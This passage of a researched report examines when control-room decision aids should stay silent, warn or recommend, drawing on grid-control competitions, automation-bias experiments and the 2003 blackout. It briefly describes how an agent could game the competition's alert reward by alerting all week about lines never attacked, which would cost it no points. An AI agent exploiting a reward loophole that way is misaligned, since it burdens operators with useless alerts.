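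The only penalty for a false warning was a smaller budget. An agent that survived the week scored 100 whether it had sent no warnings or ten. In the paper's description of trust, a relevant warning strengthens the relationship with the operator and an irrelevant one weakens it, but the budget formula does not distinguish between them. Real operators who have received 16 useless warnings may not give the 17th their full attention, even if the budget has recovered in the meantime.

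### Warning before the line fails

Several of the worst scores in 2021 came from failures soon after the opponent had disconnected an important line. If the grid collapses within 10 minutes of a disconnection, an agent that waits for the disconnection can't give 35 minutes' notice. The 2023 competition, which RTE organised with the Île-de-France region, changed the task accordingly. Agents now had to raise an alert when they might be unable to handle the loss of a line in the next hour, as Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) explains. This resembles the contingency analysis that grid operators already use, except that it also accounts for the agent's ability to respond.

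False alerts also began to cost points. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the default values for training an agent:

| After the opponent disconnects a line | Agent had alerted | Agent had not alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Grid fails within an hour | +2 | −10 |
| Grid survives the hour | −1 | +1 |

By the usual threshold calculation, an alert is worth raising when the probability of failure after the attack is above one in seven. But the reward values apply only if an attack happens, and the reward doesn't limit the number of alerts. An agent can therefore alert all week about a line that the opponent never attacks without losing any reward, even though operators would have to read those alerts.

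Artelys, a software company that competed, reports warning scores of 61, 49 and 47 for the top three agents. In its results table, its own agent came first with a total of 64.96, against 64.11 for the second. Artelys's agent ranked first because of its warning score, since the second agent was slightly better at running the grid and clearly better at using renewable energy.

Lehna and colleagues trained separate models to predict when an agent will fail. The best one could tell survival from a failure 5, 15 or 25 minutes away in 87% of cases. But half of those cases were failures, far more than any grid would produce. Suppose the model wrongly predicted failure in 13% of safe situations, and 30 of a day's 288 five-minute steps were tense enough to need a prediction. It would then give about four false warnings a day, more than double what the 2021 budget allows.

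These contests allow comparisons of how well programs warn, but they haven't included operators. *RL2Grid* (2025), a newer benchmark for agents that run power grids, still lists human involvement as an open problem.

### From the day before to the last minutes

The competition had one ideal lead time, but operators at TenneT face different kinds of decisions as an overload approaches. In two sessions in the company's control room, Koster and colleagues found that operators' reasoning depended strongly on how predictable the situation was and how much time they had.

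The researchers propose a different way of working for each of three stages. The last row of the table shows their proposals in terms of silence, warnings and recommendations.

| | Day ahead | Same day | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Time pressure | Low | Medium | High |
| What the operator needs | Groups of plans for different forecasts | A set of plans to apply in steps | One plan |
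| Suitable output | Silence, with forecasts and options on a page | A warning if the chosen plan stops working | An immediate warning, then one checked recommendation |

In their day-ahead scenario, four forecasts all show an overload but differ on where and how bad it will be. The operator looks for a plan that works under more than one forecast, then waits. A warning would add little, because the operator is already studying the problem and has nothing to carry out yet.

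Later in the day, the operator commits to a set of measures, to be used step by step as the forecast becomes clearer. The operator then tells the software to repeat its calculations with each new forecast and send an alert if the plan can no longer handle the situation. This is a good basis for a warning because the recorded plan shows that the operator already knows about the overload, and the software interrupts only when something has changed.

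The real-time scenario begins with an unexpected outage, and the software signals how urgent it is. The operator checks the plans already prepared for such an outage, then asks for a new calculation limited to one region and to less than five minutes. At this stage, a long list of options would use up time the operator needs to carry one out.

A decision aid should recommend an unfamiliar remedy earlier than a routine one, because operators need longer to check it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* suggests that TenneT's GridOptions tool could alert operators when it recommends an action they haven't seen before. The tool should give that alert during afternoon planning rather than in the last 15 minutes before the action is needed.

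The three-stage design is based on two sessions at one company, and the researchers have not yet tested whether it helps operators make better decisions. The underlying pattern is likely to hold elsewhere, since forecasts of water demand also improve as the hour approaches. But a plant disturbance that spreads in minutes may have no day-ahead stage.

### Interrupting a busy operator

Some moments in the remaining time are better for interrupting than others. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of research on when software should interrupt people, reports that interruptions are less disruptive between tasks than during them. Software can detect some of these breaks. One group of researchers estimated mental workload during route planning and document editing with average errors below 3%. Those tasks have clear steps, but an operator may be following several problems at once.

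*ErgoAssist* (2026) describes an experiment with a wearable system that reminds people to correct their posture. The system holds the reminder back while the wearer is concentrating, but sends it anyway after 30 seconds of continuous bad posture. Participants found these reminders less disruptive, and the results suggest that the timing helped them with their work.

Strain from bad posture builds up gradually, so a delay of half a minute does no harm. In a control room, the time limit has to depend on the equipment. For the overloaded line, the system could look for a pause between 15:00 and 15:05, but at 15:05 it would have to warn the operator or find someone else.

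Without such a limit, waiting for a quiet moment could be dangerous, because the disturbance that makes a warning necessary is often what makes the operator busy. The system might stay silent until the disturbance was over. Sending every warning immediately would not solve the problem either, because when the students in the simulated chemical plant had extra work, they began to ignore alarms that were mostly false.

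The system can also use workload to choose who gets the message. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes this for people who defend computer networks. It argues that their software already records signs of their workload, and criticises designs that assume a tireless reviewer. In a utility, such signs could include whether the operator is on the phone and how many alarms are waiting. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines a related idea in process control, using data on operators' behaviour to predict whether they will respond correctly to an alarm. A reliable prediction of a missed response would be a reason to involve a second person sooner. It is still unclear whether either approach improves decisions during a real disturbance.

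### Escalating in stages

A system that begins with the least intrusive output and moves up only when it has to can save attention without missing the deadline. Koster and colleagues set a similar goal for future control rooms, where software would bring the right information to the right person at the right time and keep track of progress on each task. They don't specify the steps. For the overloaded line, the steps might look like this:

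| Time | Condition | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | The forecast shows an overload | Keep it on a page the operator can open |
| By 15:05 | The operator has no plan on record | Warn the operator, at a pause if there is one |
| 15:08 | Nobody has acknowledged the warning | Warn a second operator as well |
| 15:10 | Nobody has recorded a plan, and the flow is still rising | Recommend the change at plants X and Y, if a simulation confirms it |
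| 15:16 | Nobody has acted | Withdraw that recommendation and offer a faster remedy, if there is one |

The times follow from the deadline. If the second operator heard about the problem only at 15:15, they would bring a fresh view but have no time to act on it. The withdrawal at 15:16 matters because the recommendation was right at 15:10, but by 15:20 the plants could no longer respond in time. An operator who followed it then might believe the problem was solved.

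An acknowledgement should record how the operator is responding to the warning. The operator could choose between "I am handling this", "this is not a problem" with a reason, and "please pass this on". The first answer stops the reminders, but the system should keep monitoring the line and alert the operator again if the flow hasn't begun to fall by the time the operator's plan should have worked.

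The same applies when the operator gives a reason for dismissing a warning. At Marshall, the operators attributed the alarms to column separation, and the mistake persisted through two shift changes. If they had entered that explanation with a time limit, say an hour of pumping, the system could have raised the warning again when the limit expired. It could also have shown the unresolved warning to each new shift, whose members had not chosen that explanation themselves.

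Warning a second person uses that person's attention too, so an attention budget should count both interruptions. Two people who have received the same warning may each assume that the other is dealing with it. The system should therefore show the second operator who received the warning first and when, and show both operators who has taken it on. At night or in a small water company, there may be no second operator in the room, and the next person could be an engineer at home who needs 20 minutes to log in. The system then has to send the first warning earlier or skip the second warning.

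The budget also needs an exception that the competition didn't allow. An agent that had used its three warnings had to stay silent even if the grid was about to fail. A control room could instead raise the warning threshold as the budget runs down, so that early, uncertain warnings are dropped first, and reserve some warnings for severe problems where waiting any longer would make the warning useless.

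## How operators use recommendations, including wrong ones

An operator who receives a recommendation has less work to do. For the overloaded line, checking a proposed remedy takes 5 minutes, while investigating a warning and finding a remedy takes 11.

After a warning, the operator works out why the flow on a line is rising, thinks of several remedies, tries them in a simulator and picks one. A recommendation replaces most of this search with an answer to accept or reject, so the operator looks mainly at the readings relevant to that answer. But searching also reveals things the operator wasn't looking for, such as a neighbouring line that is nearly full, or a repair that will shut plant X at four o'clock. An operator who only checks whether lowering plant X's output would relieve the first line may never open the page that shows either of these.

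Operators may also check less as they gain experience with the aid, because after 20 good recommendations another check seems barely worth the time. In experiments, people kept checking more than this reasoning suggests, but the checks didn't protect them from wrong recommendations as well as one would hope.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid that has always been right can fail by giving no advice or wrong advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared these two failures in a process-control simulation. One group diagnosed faults without an aid. Two other groups first completed several trials in which the aid was always correct. Then, unexpectedly, the aid gave one of these groups no advice and the other wrong advice.

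Correct advice made diagnosis faster and more accurate and lowered the workload. Wrong or missing advice made all three worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. When advice was missing, people mostly took longer and lost a little accuracy, presumably because they noticed it was missing and did the diagnosis themselves. Earlier comparisons had been hard to interpret because participants differed in how much they expected each kind of error.

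The decision rule's invented loss of 80 for a wrong remedy may be too low if wrong advice steers operators away from a diagnosis they would have made alone. If the loss is 120, recommending is better than warning only when the remedy is right at least 82% of the time, up from 71% at a loss of 80.

### One wrong diagnosis in a simulated spacecraft

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) counted how many people followed wrong advice, which is called a commission error. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve stuck or a sensor failed, the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair.

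After a day of training, three groups of 14 students used different versions of an aid, and a fourth group had none. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then got the next one wrong. On those 18 faults, the aided students' first repair order was right almost every time, compared with 91% of the time in the group without an aid.

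| What the aid provided | Students who got that fault wrong |
|---|---|
| A diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
| A diagnosis and a list of actions | 7 of 14 |
| A diagnosis and actions, which it carried out once the student confirmed | 5 of 14 |
| No aid | 1 of 14 |

Nearly all the students who used the aid identified the first 18 faults correctly, but it misled nearly half of them on the nineteenth. That fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 unaided students identified it.

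The differences between the three aids could be due to chance, so this experiment gives no sign that naming an action is more dangerous than naming only a cause. Two earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues describe did find such a difference. In one, commercial pilots in a simulator dealt with ice on the wings or the tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and the other also told the pilots how to respond. Wrong information made pilots perform worse than they did without an aid, more so when the aid also told them how to respond. In the other study, on military command decisions, wrong advice did the most damage when the aid presented one specific recommendation as the best.

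The result may have differed because each diagnosis in the spacecraft task pointed to one repair, so the list of actions added nothing to the choice the researchers were measuring. A diagnosis can also imply an action in a control room where every cause has a standard remedy. If a warning on the pipeline near Marshall had read "column separation", the operators would have taken it as advice to pump. A warning meant to leave the decision open should therefore report what the instruments show, and name a cause only if the system is fairly sure of it.

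### Looking at the evidence and missing it

In the spacecraft experiment, students with an aid opened about 93% of the readings they needed to verify each correct diagnosis, and this share didn't fall over two hours. That doesn't fit the obvious explanation for commission errors, which is that people stop checking. Checks were least complete for the hardest faults, which students could confirm only by trying a control action. The group whose aid automated the most was the most likely to skip that step.

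Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that contradicted it. These 11 spent about as long on each reading as they did when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. A reviewer who saw only a log of opened screens would have concluded that all 11 had checked the diagnosis thoroughly.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) studied this with 88 engineering students and the same simulation. The program stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's final, wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the student had just seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed, and three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. Only one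 student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway, and he couldn't explain why.

The classic description of automation bias, in which a person weighs the evidence against the machine's answer and accepts the answer anyway, therefore fits only one of the 11 cases. The other ten students never noticed the contradiction. An instruction to check every recommendation would have helped at most the six who skipped readings, and all the students had already received that instruction. The four who checked the readings but missed the contradiction would have needed a screen that showed the expected value beside the actual one. For instance, it could state that the nitrogen flow should be normal if the diagnosis is right, and highlight that it is low. None of these experiments included such a display.

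### Training with an aid that fails

Reichenbach and colleagues also showed half of the students one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The final error, on the last fault, came after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

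One earlier failure cut commission errors from 9 in 44 to 2 in 44. A longer run of correct advice made no significant difference, but 20 diagnoses is a short record compared with the thousands a control room might see.

The early failure also lowered students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. As it returned, they kept opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had never seen the aid fail.

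In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, with 24 participants, seeing the aid fail on rare occasions during practice made people check its later diagnoses significantly more thoroughly. But about a fifth of the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis, and they tended to be the ones who checked least.

Practicing only with correct recommendations prepares operators poorly for wrong ones. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that both experts and novices monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't fix this. Grid operators who already train for weeks each year could be given a few wrong recommendations in the simulator, including some that look right until the operator opens one particular reading. These errors should stay out of the live system, because an operator who knows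 it contains planted mistakes has a reason to doubt good advice in an emergency.

How long the benefit lasts is unknown. In the experiment with 88 students, the second failure came at most about two hours after the first, but an operator might go a year between wrong recommendations.

### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Newer experiments test AI advice on tasks closer to a plant operator's. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the simulated formaldehyde plant. The participants, graduate students in chemical engineering, all had alarms and written procedures on screen, and about half also had the AI's recommendations.

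The group with AI reacted sooner, restored normal conditions faster, followed the expert response more closely and reported a lower workload. But the final outcomes for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. Similarly, operators in the ethylene study felt less burdened when they had a shorter alarm list, but they did not flare less gas.

Eye-tracking showed that during the critical alarm, participants with AI looked mostly at its suggestion and the control they had to move, and less at the procedure. Recommendations are meant to reduce searching in this way, but less searching may also have lowered situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening, why, and what will happen next. Participants with AI scored lower on both awareness measures. The same paper's abstract nevertheless reports an increase in awareness, and the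 paper doesn't reconcile the two. A companion article, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues' *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), is consistent with the lower scores. It describes a trade-off in which performance improves and workload falls, but people may lose awareness as they come to depend on the advice.

Within the AI group, participants who acknowledged more suggestions scored higher on one of the awareness measures. People can evidently follow advice and still understand the plant, though the correlation may only mean that the more capable students did both.

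*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared four combinations of alarms and procedures in a study of 92 volunteers using the same simulated plant. The group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated the support from its procedures slightly higher than the other groups did, including the group with AI. The three articles appear to draw on one series of experiments, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

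None of this tests commission errors. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as ideal and measured participants by how closely they matched those settings. If awareness did fall, it would matter most when a suggestion was wrong, but the experiment included no wrong suggestions. The gains in speed are still credible. In an older experiment that Abbas and colleagues summarise, 32 graduate students used software to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant, and their errors and decision time both fell by a quarter.

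### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Many researchers expect that the more work automation does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails, because they have lost track of the situation. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this to felling trees, because taller trees fall harder. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 studies and found the predicted pattern.

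Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the prediction holds for professionals. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only 4 of the 18 studies used anyone but students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they therefore tested the prediction with licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant.

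The crews used a computerised procedure system that did none, some or most of the work of each step. They first spent about half an hour testing the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor system, and one of these stuck open. A later disturbance, followed by an automatic shutdown of the reactor, made the stuck valve dangerous, and the crew had to close another valve to isolate it. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose as the procedure system did more of the work. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on how well the crews handled the valve failure.

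Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not properly tested this effect, because a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. Nobody would expect a working assistant to make people worse at handling a broken valve. They also objected to the awareness measure. After the scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

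The reply also noted that, with only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect on performance. It added that operators reported more trouble staying in the loop when the system did more of the work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had listed that result as support for the lumberjack model, and it was statistically clearer than the rise in awareness.

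In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis ample statistical power, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. This answers the objection about the number of crews fairly well, but not the first objection, because the procedure system didn't fail in those data either.

Their other simulator studies add only a little evidence. In a 2002 study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system, but a summary table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Specialists searched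 the records for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop, but the expected loss of performance did not appear.

The nuclear experiments give good reason to doubt that more automation always reduces a trained crew's awareness. The loss suggested by the formaldehyde plant study may not occur among a utility's own operators, who know their process far better than the students did. But the nuclear experiments don't show whether such a crew would catch a wrong recommendation. The most direct evidence about professionals comes from the icing study, in which wrong advice misled pilots.

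### Several options instead of one

TenneT's GridOptions gives operators a choice of strategies for preventing an overload. When a system offers one answer, the operator can accept it without thinking of another. With two or three, the operator has to compare them and may notice a drawback the software doesn't account for, such as a switch that has been slow to close lately. The military study lends this some support, since wrong advice did the most harm when it was given as one best answer.

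However, options from one program can all be wrong for the same reason. If a meter overstates the flow on a line, every strategy will solve a problem that doesn't exist, and choosing among them may make the operator feel more thorough than they have been. Comparing options also takes time, so it suits day-ahead planning better than the last minutes before an overload. TenneT's use of the tool shows that operators can work with several options, but not that they choose better than they would with one. A simulator trial with a deliberately bad option among the good ones could test this.

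### Checking the action in a simulation first

A grid company can screen out many wrong recommendations before the operator sees them. Before showing the proposal for plants X and Y, the software takes the state estimator's latest picture of the network, changes the two outputs, and recalculates the flow on every line. If the flow on the first line falls from 1,060 to 970 MVA but the flow on a second line, rated at 900 MVA, rises from 850 to 920, the software rejects the proposal. If the proposal passes, the software repeats the calculation with each important line or generator out of service in turn, because an action that is safe now can leave the grid unable to survive the next failure. It also has to confirm that both plants can change their output in time.

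This remedy has the clearest mechanism because it removes errors without relying on anyone's attention. NREL's design for eGridGPT includes the same step.

The check can only find errors that the model can represent. If a simulation starts from a false reading, it will pass an action that fits that reading. At Milford Haven, for example, a simulation would have treated the shut valve as open because the control system showed it as open.

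A label such as "verified by simulation" could make operators check less, even though the remaining errors are the ones the simulation cannot find. It would be better to show the calculated flows before and after the action, along with the time of the measurements and any readings the state estimator rejected. The operator can then leave the arithmetic to the software and use the available time to check whether it started from the system's actual state.

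### Asking the operator first

A system can also withhold its answer until the operator has recorded a judgement. In the spacecraft experiment, 13 of 14 people without an aid identified a fault that nearly half of those with the aid got wrong. If the aided students had entered their own diagnosis first, most would probably have been right and would have seen that the aid disagreed with them.

That is an inference from the unaided group, because the experiment didn't include this condition. Noti and Chen had every participant make an estimate before any advice appeared, so their study can't show whether doing so helped.

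Asking operators for a remedy before showing them the system's gives up much of the time that a recommendation saves, because finding one alone takes the full 11 minutes. A quicker version asks only for the cause, with a few choices such as rising demand, a line out of service or a faulty meter, and takes seconds. But people may defend an answer once they have given it, as the operators at Marshall did. If the operator's answer differs from the system's, the system should show which reading would settle the matter, not simply ask the operator to reconsider.

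### Explaining the recommendation

An explanation should let the operator see when a recommendation is based on something false. Wickens argues that showing people how the automation reached its answer, known as transparency, can reduce the drop in performance when the automation is wrong. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants who found the AI's suggestions easier to understand also had higher awareness on one measure. This is only a correlation, and people who understood the plant better would probably have found the suggestions clearer anyway.

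Giving reasons for a recommendation may do little to help operators catch errors. The people who looked at the contradicting numbers took in something else, and a paragraph of reasons would have given them more to skim. A wrong recommendation can also come with good reasons. The explanation "Lowering plant X's output relieves the line because most of its power flows through it" may be true even when the recommendation is wrong because plant X is about to shut down.

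An explanation is more useful if it gives the operator something to test. For the overloaded line, it could be two short statements: the proposal assumes that plant X can drop 150 megawatts in 12 minutes, and the flow on the line should start to fall by 15:20. The operator can check the assumption by telephone before acting and the predicted drop in flow on the screen afterwards.

### When to leave the action out

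A plain warning is safer when the operator would have no time to check a recommendation and a wrong one would be hard to reverse. Suppose the system finds its remedy only at 15:14, two minutes before the last useful moment for plants X and Y. The operator can't complete a five-minute check, so the recommendation amounts to an order. That may be acceptable for an action the operator can undo in a minute, but not for disconnecting customers, unless the company has decided beforehand that operators should do so whenever certain readings pass certain limits.

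A warning is better than a recommendation when the system detects a problem well but provides little information about its cause. A leak detector in a water network may correctly report a loss of water but be unable to identify which valve to close. If it recommends a valve anyway, the crew may spend an hour at the wrong end of the district. A warning that shows the affected area and the raw flow readings lets people who know where the old pipes are decide where to search.

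The system should also withhold a recommendation that depends on one sensor when another reading disagrees with that sensor. It should report the disagreement instead, because any remedy it named would be right only if it had guessed correctly which instrument was broken.

A decision aid can sometimes still give advice when the cause is uncertain. A holding action that does little harm under every plausible explanation, such as keeping the pipeline shut at Marshall, is often a better recommendation than the remedy for the most likely one. It also gives the operator time to find the cause.

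### Advice from language models

The aids in these experiments gave a short diagnosis or a number. Tools based on language models give fluent answers and take follow-up questions, and some, such as EPRI's alarm assistant, now suggest actions. The experiments on commission errors predate such tools, so we don't yet know how often operators would follow the tools' mistakes.

Operators may make more commission errors with a language model than students did in the spacecraft simulation. A student who doubted the diagnosis could check it only against the instruments. An operator who doubts a language model can ask it why, and may mistake a convincing answer for an independent check, even though it comes from the same model that made the mistake. The model can also give the operator a reason to dismiss the one reading that doesn't fit.

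The same ability could also help the operator. A language model can list the readings that would prove its proposal wrong, or find the paragraph in the procedures that forbids it, faster than a person can. This is a real check only if the readings come directly from the measurement system and the paragraph from the approved document, without the model rewording either. When a power-flow program rejects every action the model proposes, the system should send a warning that includes the failed attempts. If the operator knows that three obvious remedies overload another line, they can skip those and look for others.

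## What silence tells the operator and how it can mislead

A quiet screen can have at least four meanings and, unlike a wrong recommendation, gives the operator nothing to check. The table shows each meaning for a power line at 15:00 on a hot day.

| Why the system is silent | Example | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| All is normal | The forecast keeps the flow well below the line's rating | Get on with other work |
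| The evidence is below the threshold | An overload has a probability of 2%, and the system warns at 2.8% | Get on with other work, but take any other sign of trouble seriously |
| The situation is outside what the system can judge | The line belongs to a neighbouring company and isn't in the model | Watch the line by other means |
| The system has stopped working | The forecasting program froze at 14:20 | Watch everything by other means and get the program restarted |

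In the first two cases the software has assessed the line and found too little reason to interrupt, while in the last two it has assessed nothing. An operator who can't tell these cases apart will usually assume that all is normal, because it nearly always is. When it isn't, the operator makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

### Why nearly every silence is correct

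Where problems are rare, almost any system has a high negative predictive value (NPV), the percentage of silent cases in which there is no problem. This is true even of a system that has stopped working. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise that when its system is silent, there is no problem in more than 99.9% of cases.

Suppose a system makes 100,000 checks, 100 of them during a real problem, and has a false alarm rate of 1%. The table compares versions of this system at three hit rates with one that has stopped working and never signals.

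| Hit rate | Problems missed | NPV | Probability of a problem after a worrying phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 of 100 | 99.99% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 50 of 100 | 99.95% | 11% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 99.91% | 19% |
| System stopped | 100 of 100 | 99.90% | 20% |

The stopped system misses ten times as many problems as the best one, but its negative predictive value is lower by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A utility should therefore ask what share of real problems the system misses. That share is harder to measure, because a miss enters the records only if an alarm, a field crew or a customer reveals it.

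The last column shows how much the silence should reassure an operator who has another reason for concern. Suppose a neighbouring company phones to report something odd, and the call alone would put the probability of a problem at 20%, or odds of 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the share of problems in which the system is silent, divided by the share of normal situations in which it is silent. For the best system that gives 0.25 × 0.10/0.99, or about 0.025, so the operator can reasonably be much less worried. A stopped system is silent whether or not there is a problem, so its silence shouldn't change the operator's mind. The calculation assumes that the caller and the system don't depend on the same readings.

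### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

Operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, received several such calls on the day of the largest blackout in North America's history. The blackout began at 4:11 p.m. and cut power to 50 million people (CBC News, *INDEPTH*, 2003). *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, gives these times for the two hours before it.

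| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls, and no more alarms arrive |
| 14:32 | The neighbouring utility AEP calls about a shared line that opened and reclosed at 14:27; FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and disconnects |
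| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again; the operator replies that there have been no alarms and so sees no problem |
| 15:32 | A second major line disconnects |
| 15:41 | The line AEP had called about disconnects for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating" |

FirstEnergy's operators went 88 minutes without working alarms before one of them reported a computer problem. They treated the silence as evidence against what callers told them, although with the alarms down it was not evidence of anything.

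The alarm program had stalled on a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. When the first server failed, the stalled program moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. The rest of the control system generally kept collecting valid measurements. Operators who knew about the failure could have checked the displays by hand, though this would have been slow. While both servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed in one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds.

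There were signs of the failure, but they either didn't reach the operators or didn't look like a failure. The servers automatically paged the computer staff, who didn't tell the control room. After the restart, a diagnostic check showed every program running, and the staff didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement. The task force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported this.

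Silence also misled people at MISO, the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy. One of its tools monitored selected groups of lines. After the first line disconnected, the tool still modeled it as in service, so it did not predict that losing the second would cause an overload. The tool also could not have detected trouble south of the Star substation, because its model didn't include that area.

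Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. The three lines tripped below their emergency ratings because trees had grown too close to them, and FirstEnergy did not routinely study what would happen if it lost another line. The second line tripped only 26 minutes after the first. NERC, which sets North America's grid reliability standards, attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, not to the failed alarm software (*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, 2004). Still, operators can't compensate for losing a line if they don't know they have lost it.

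An advisory system that relied on FirstEnergy's alarm list would have gone silent when the list did. One that read the measurements directly could have kept working, since AEP and MISO received accurate data from FirstEnergy throughout.

### How people watch a system that misses faults

An operator could guard against misses by also watching the raw readings, but this defeats part of the system's purpose. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) measured how people make this trade-off.

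The 65 students in the study worked in a simulated cockpit for three blocks of ten minutes. They kept a drifting cursor on target with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks and watched four engine gauges. The gauges showed 16 faults in each block, and the student had ten seconds to notice each one and press the right key. One group had no alarm. For the other four groups, a red light signalled 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 faults and never gave a false alarm. The researchers told these students that the light was imperfect, but not how often it failed.

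| Faults the alarm signalled | Faults that student and alarm caught together | Unsignalled faults that students caught |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73% | – |
| 69% | 91% | 75% |
| 75% | 92% | 71% |
| 88% | 93% | 58% |
| 94% | 96% | 51% |

The last column comes from an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*. The column's downward trend could be due to chance, since the best alarm missed only one fault per block, leaving each student only three to catch. If the trend is real, a better alarm gets less backup from the person using it. The best alarm still helped, because students who had it missed fewer than one fault per block, while students with no alarm missed more than four.

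Eye-tracking showed that students with the two best alarms spent a small and steady share of their time looking at the gauges. Those with the worst alarm looked at them more with each block, until they were looking as much as the students with no alarm. These differences appeared only while the alarm was silent. Once the light came on, all the groups looked at the gauges for similar lengths of time, which fits the earlier evidence that misses don't weaken people's response to a signal.

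The extra watching took attention from the joystick task. The students with the worst alarm started as the most accurate group but got worse, while all the others improved, and by the last block the groups were about equal. Onnasch and colleagues see this as support for the rule that an aid less than about 70% reliable doesn't help. Their detection figures suggest otherwise, because even the worst alarm raised the share of faults caught from 73% to 91%, although it saved no attention.

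The students could adjust because a gauge failed about every 38 seconds. After 20 minutes, the two groups with the worst alarms estimated their alarm's reliability fairly accurately, and the other two underestimated it. An operator who sees one real fault a month can't learn a miss rate this way. Onnasch and colleagues also warn that half an hour is too short to show whether people can keep up the extra watching.

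### Omission errors and experience

People also miss faults without an aid, so the aid may not be the cause of a missed fault. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people's performance on the same events with and without an aid. It attributes the omission errors to having the aid, not to a general tendency towards complacency. The aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly.

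In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested a remedy with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students ran the same simulated spacecraft life-support system as in the experiments on wrong diagnoses. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail. For half the students, the aid also stayed silent on two of the ten training faults, and the researchers told them afterwards which faults they had missed.

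In the main session the aid handled nine faults correctly and was silent on the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault before conditions in the cabin became critical, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent faults in training. When the aid was silent again three faults later, the rate fell to 22% in the first group and remained 18% in the second, so the first group had learned nearly as much from one real miss as the second had from training.

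The lesson didn't carry over to wrong advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with similar rates in both groups. Simulator training therefore needs to include faults on which the aid stays silent as well as wrong recommendations.

A talk about automation bias can't replace this experience. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about such errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events their automated devices didn't report. A second operator therefore adds little protection if both take the aid's silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

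These silences were harder to notice than the missing diagnosis in Wickens and Clegg's experiment, where people knew they had a fault to diagnose.

### Showing that the system is running

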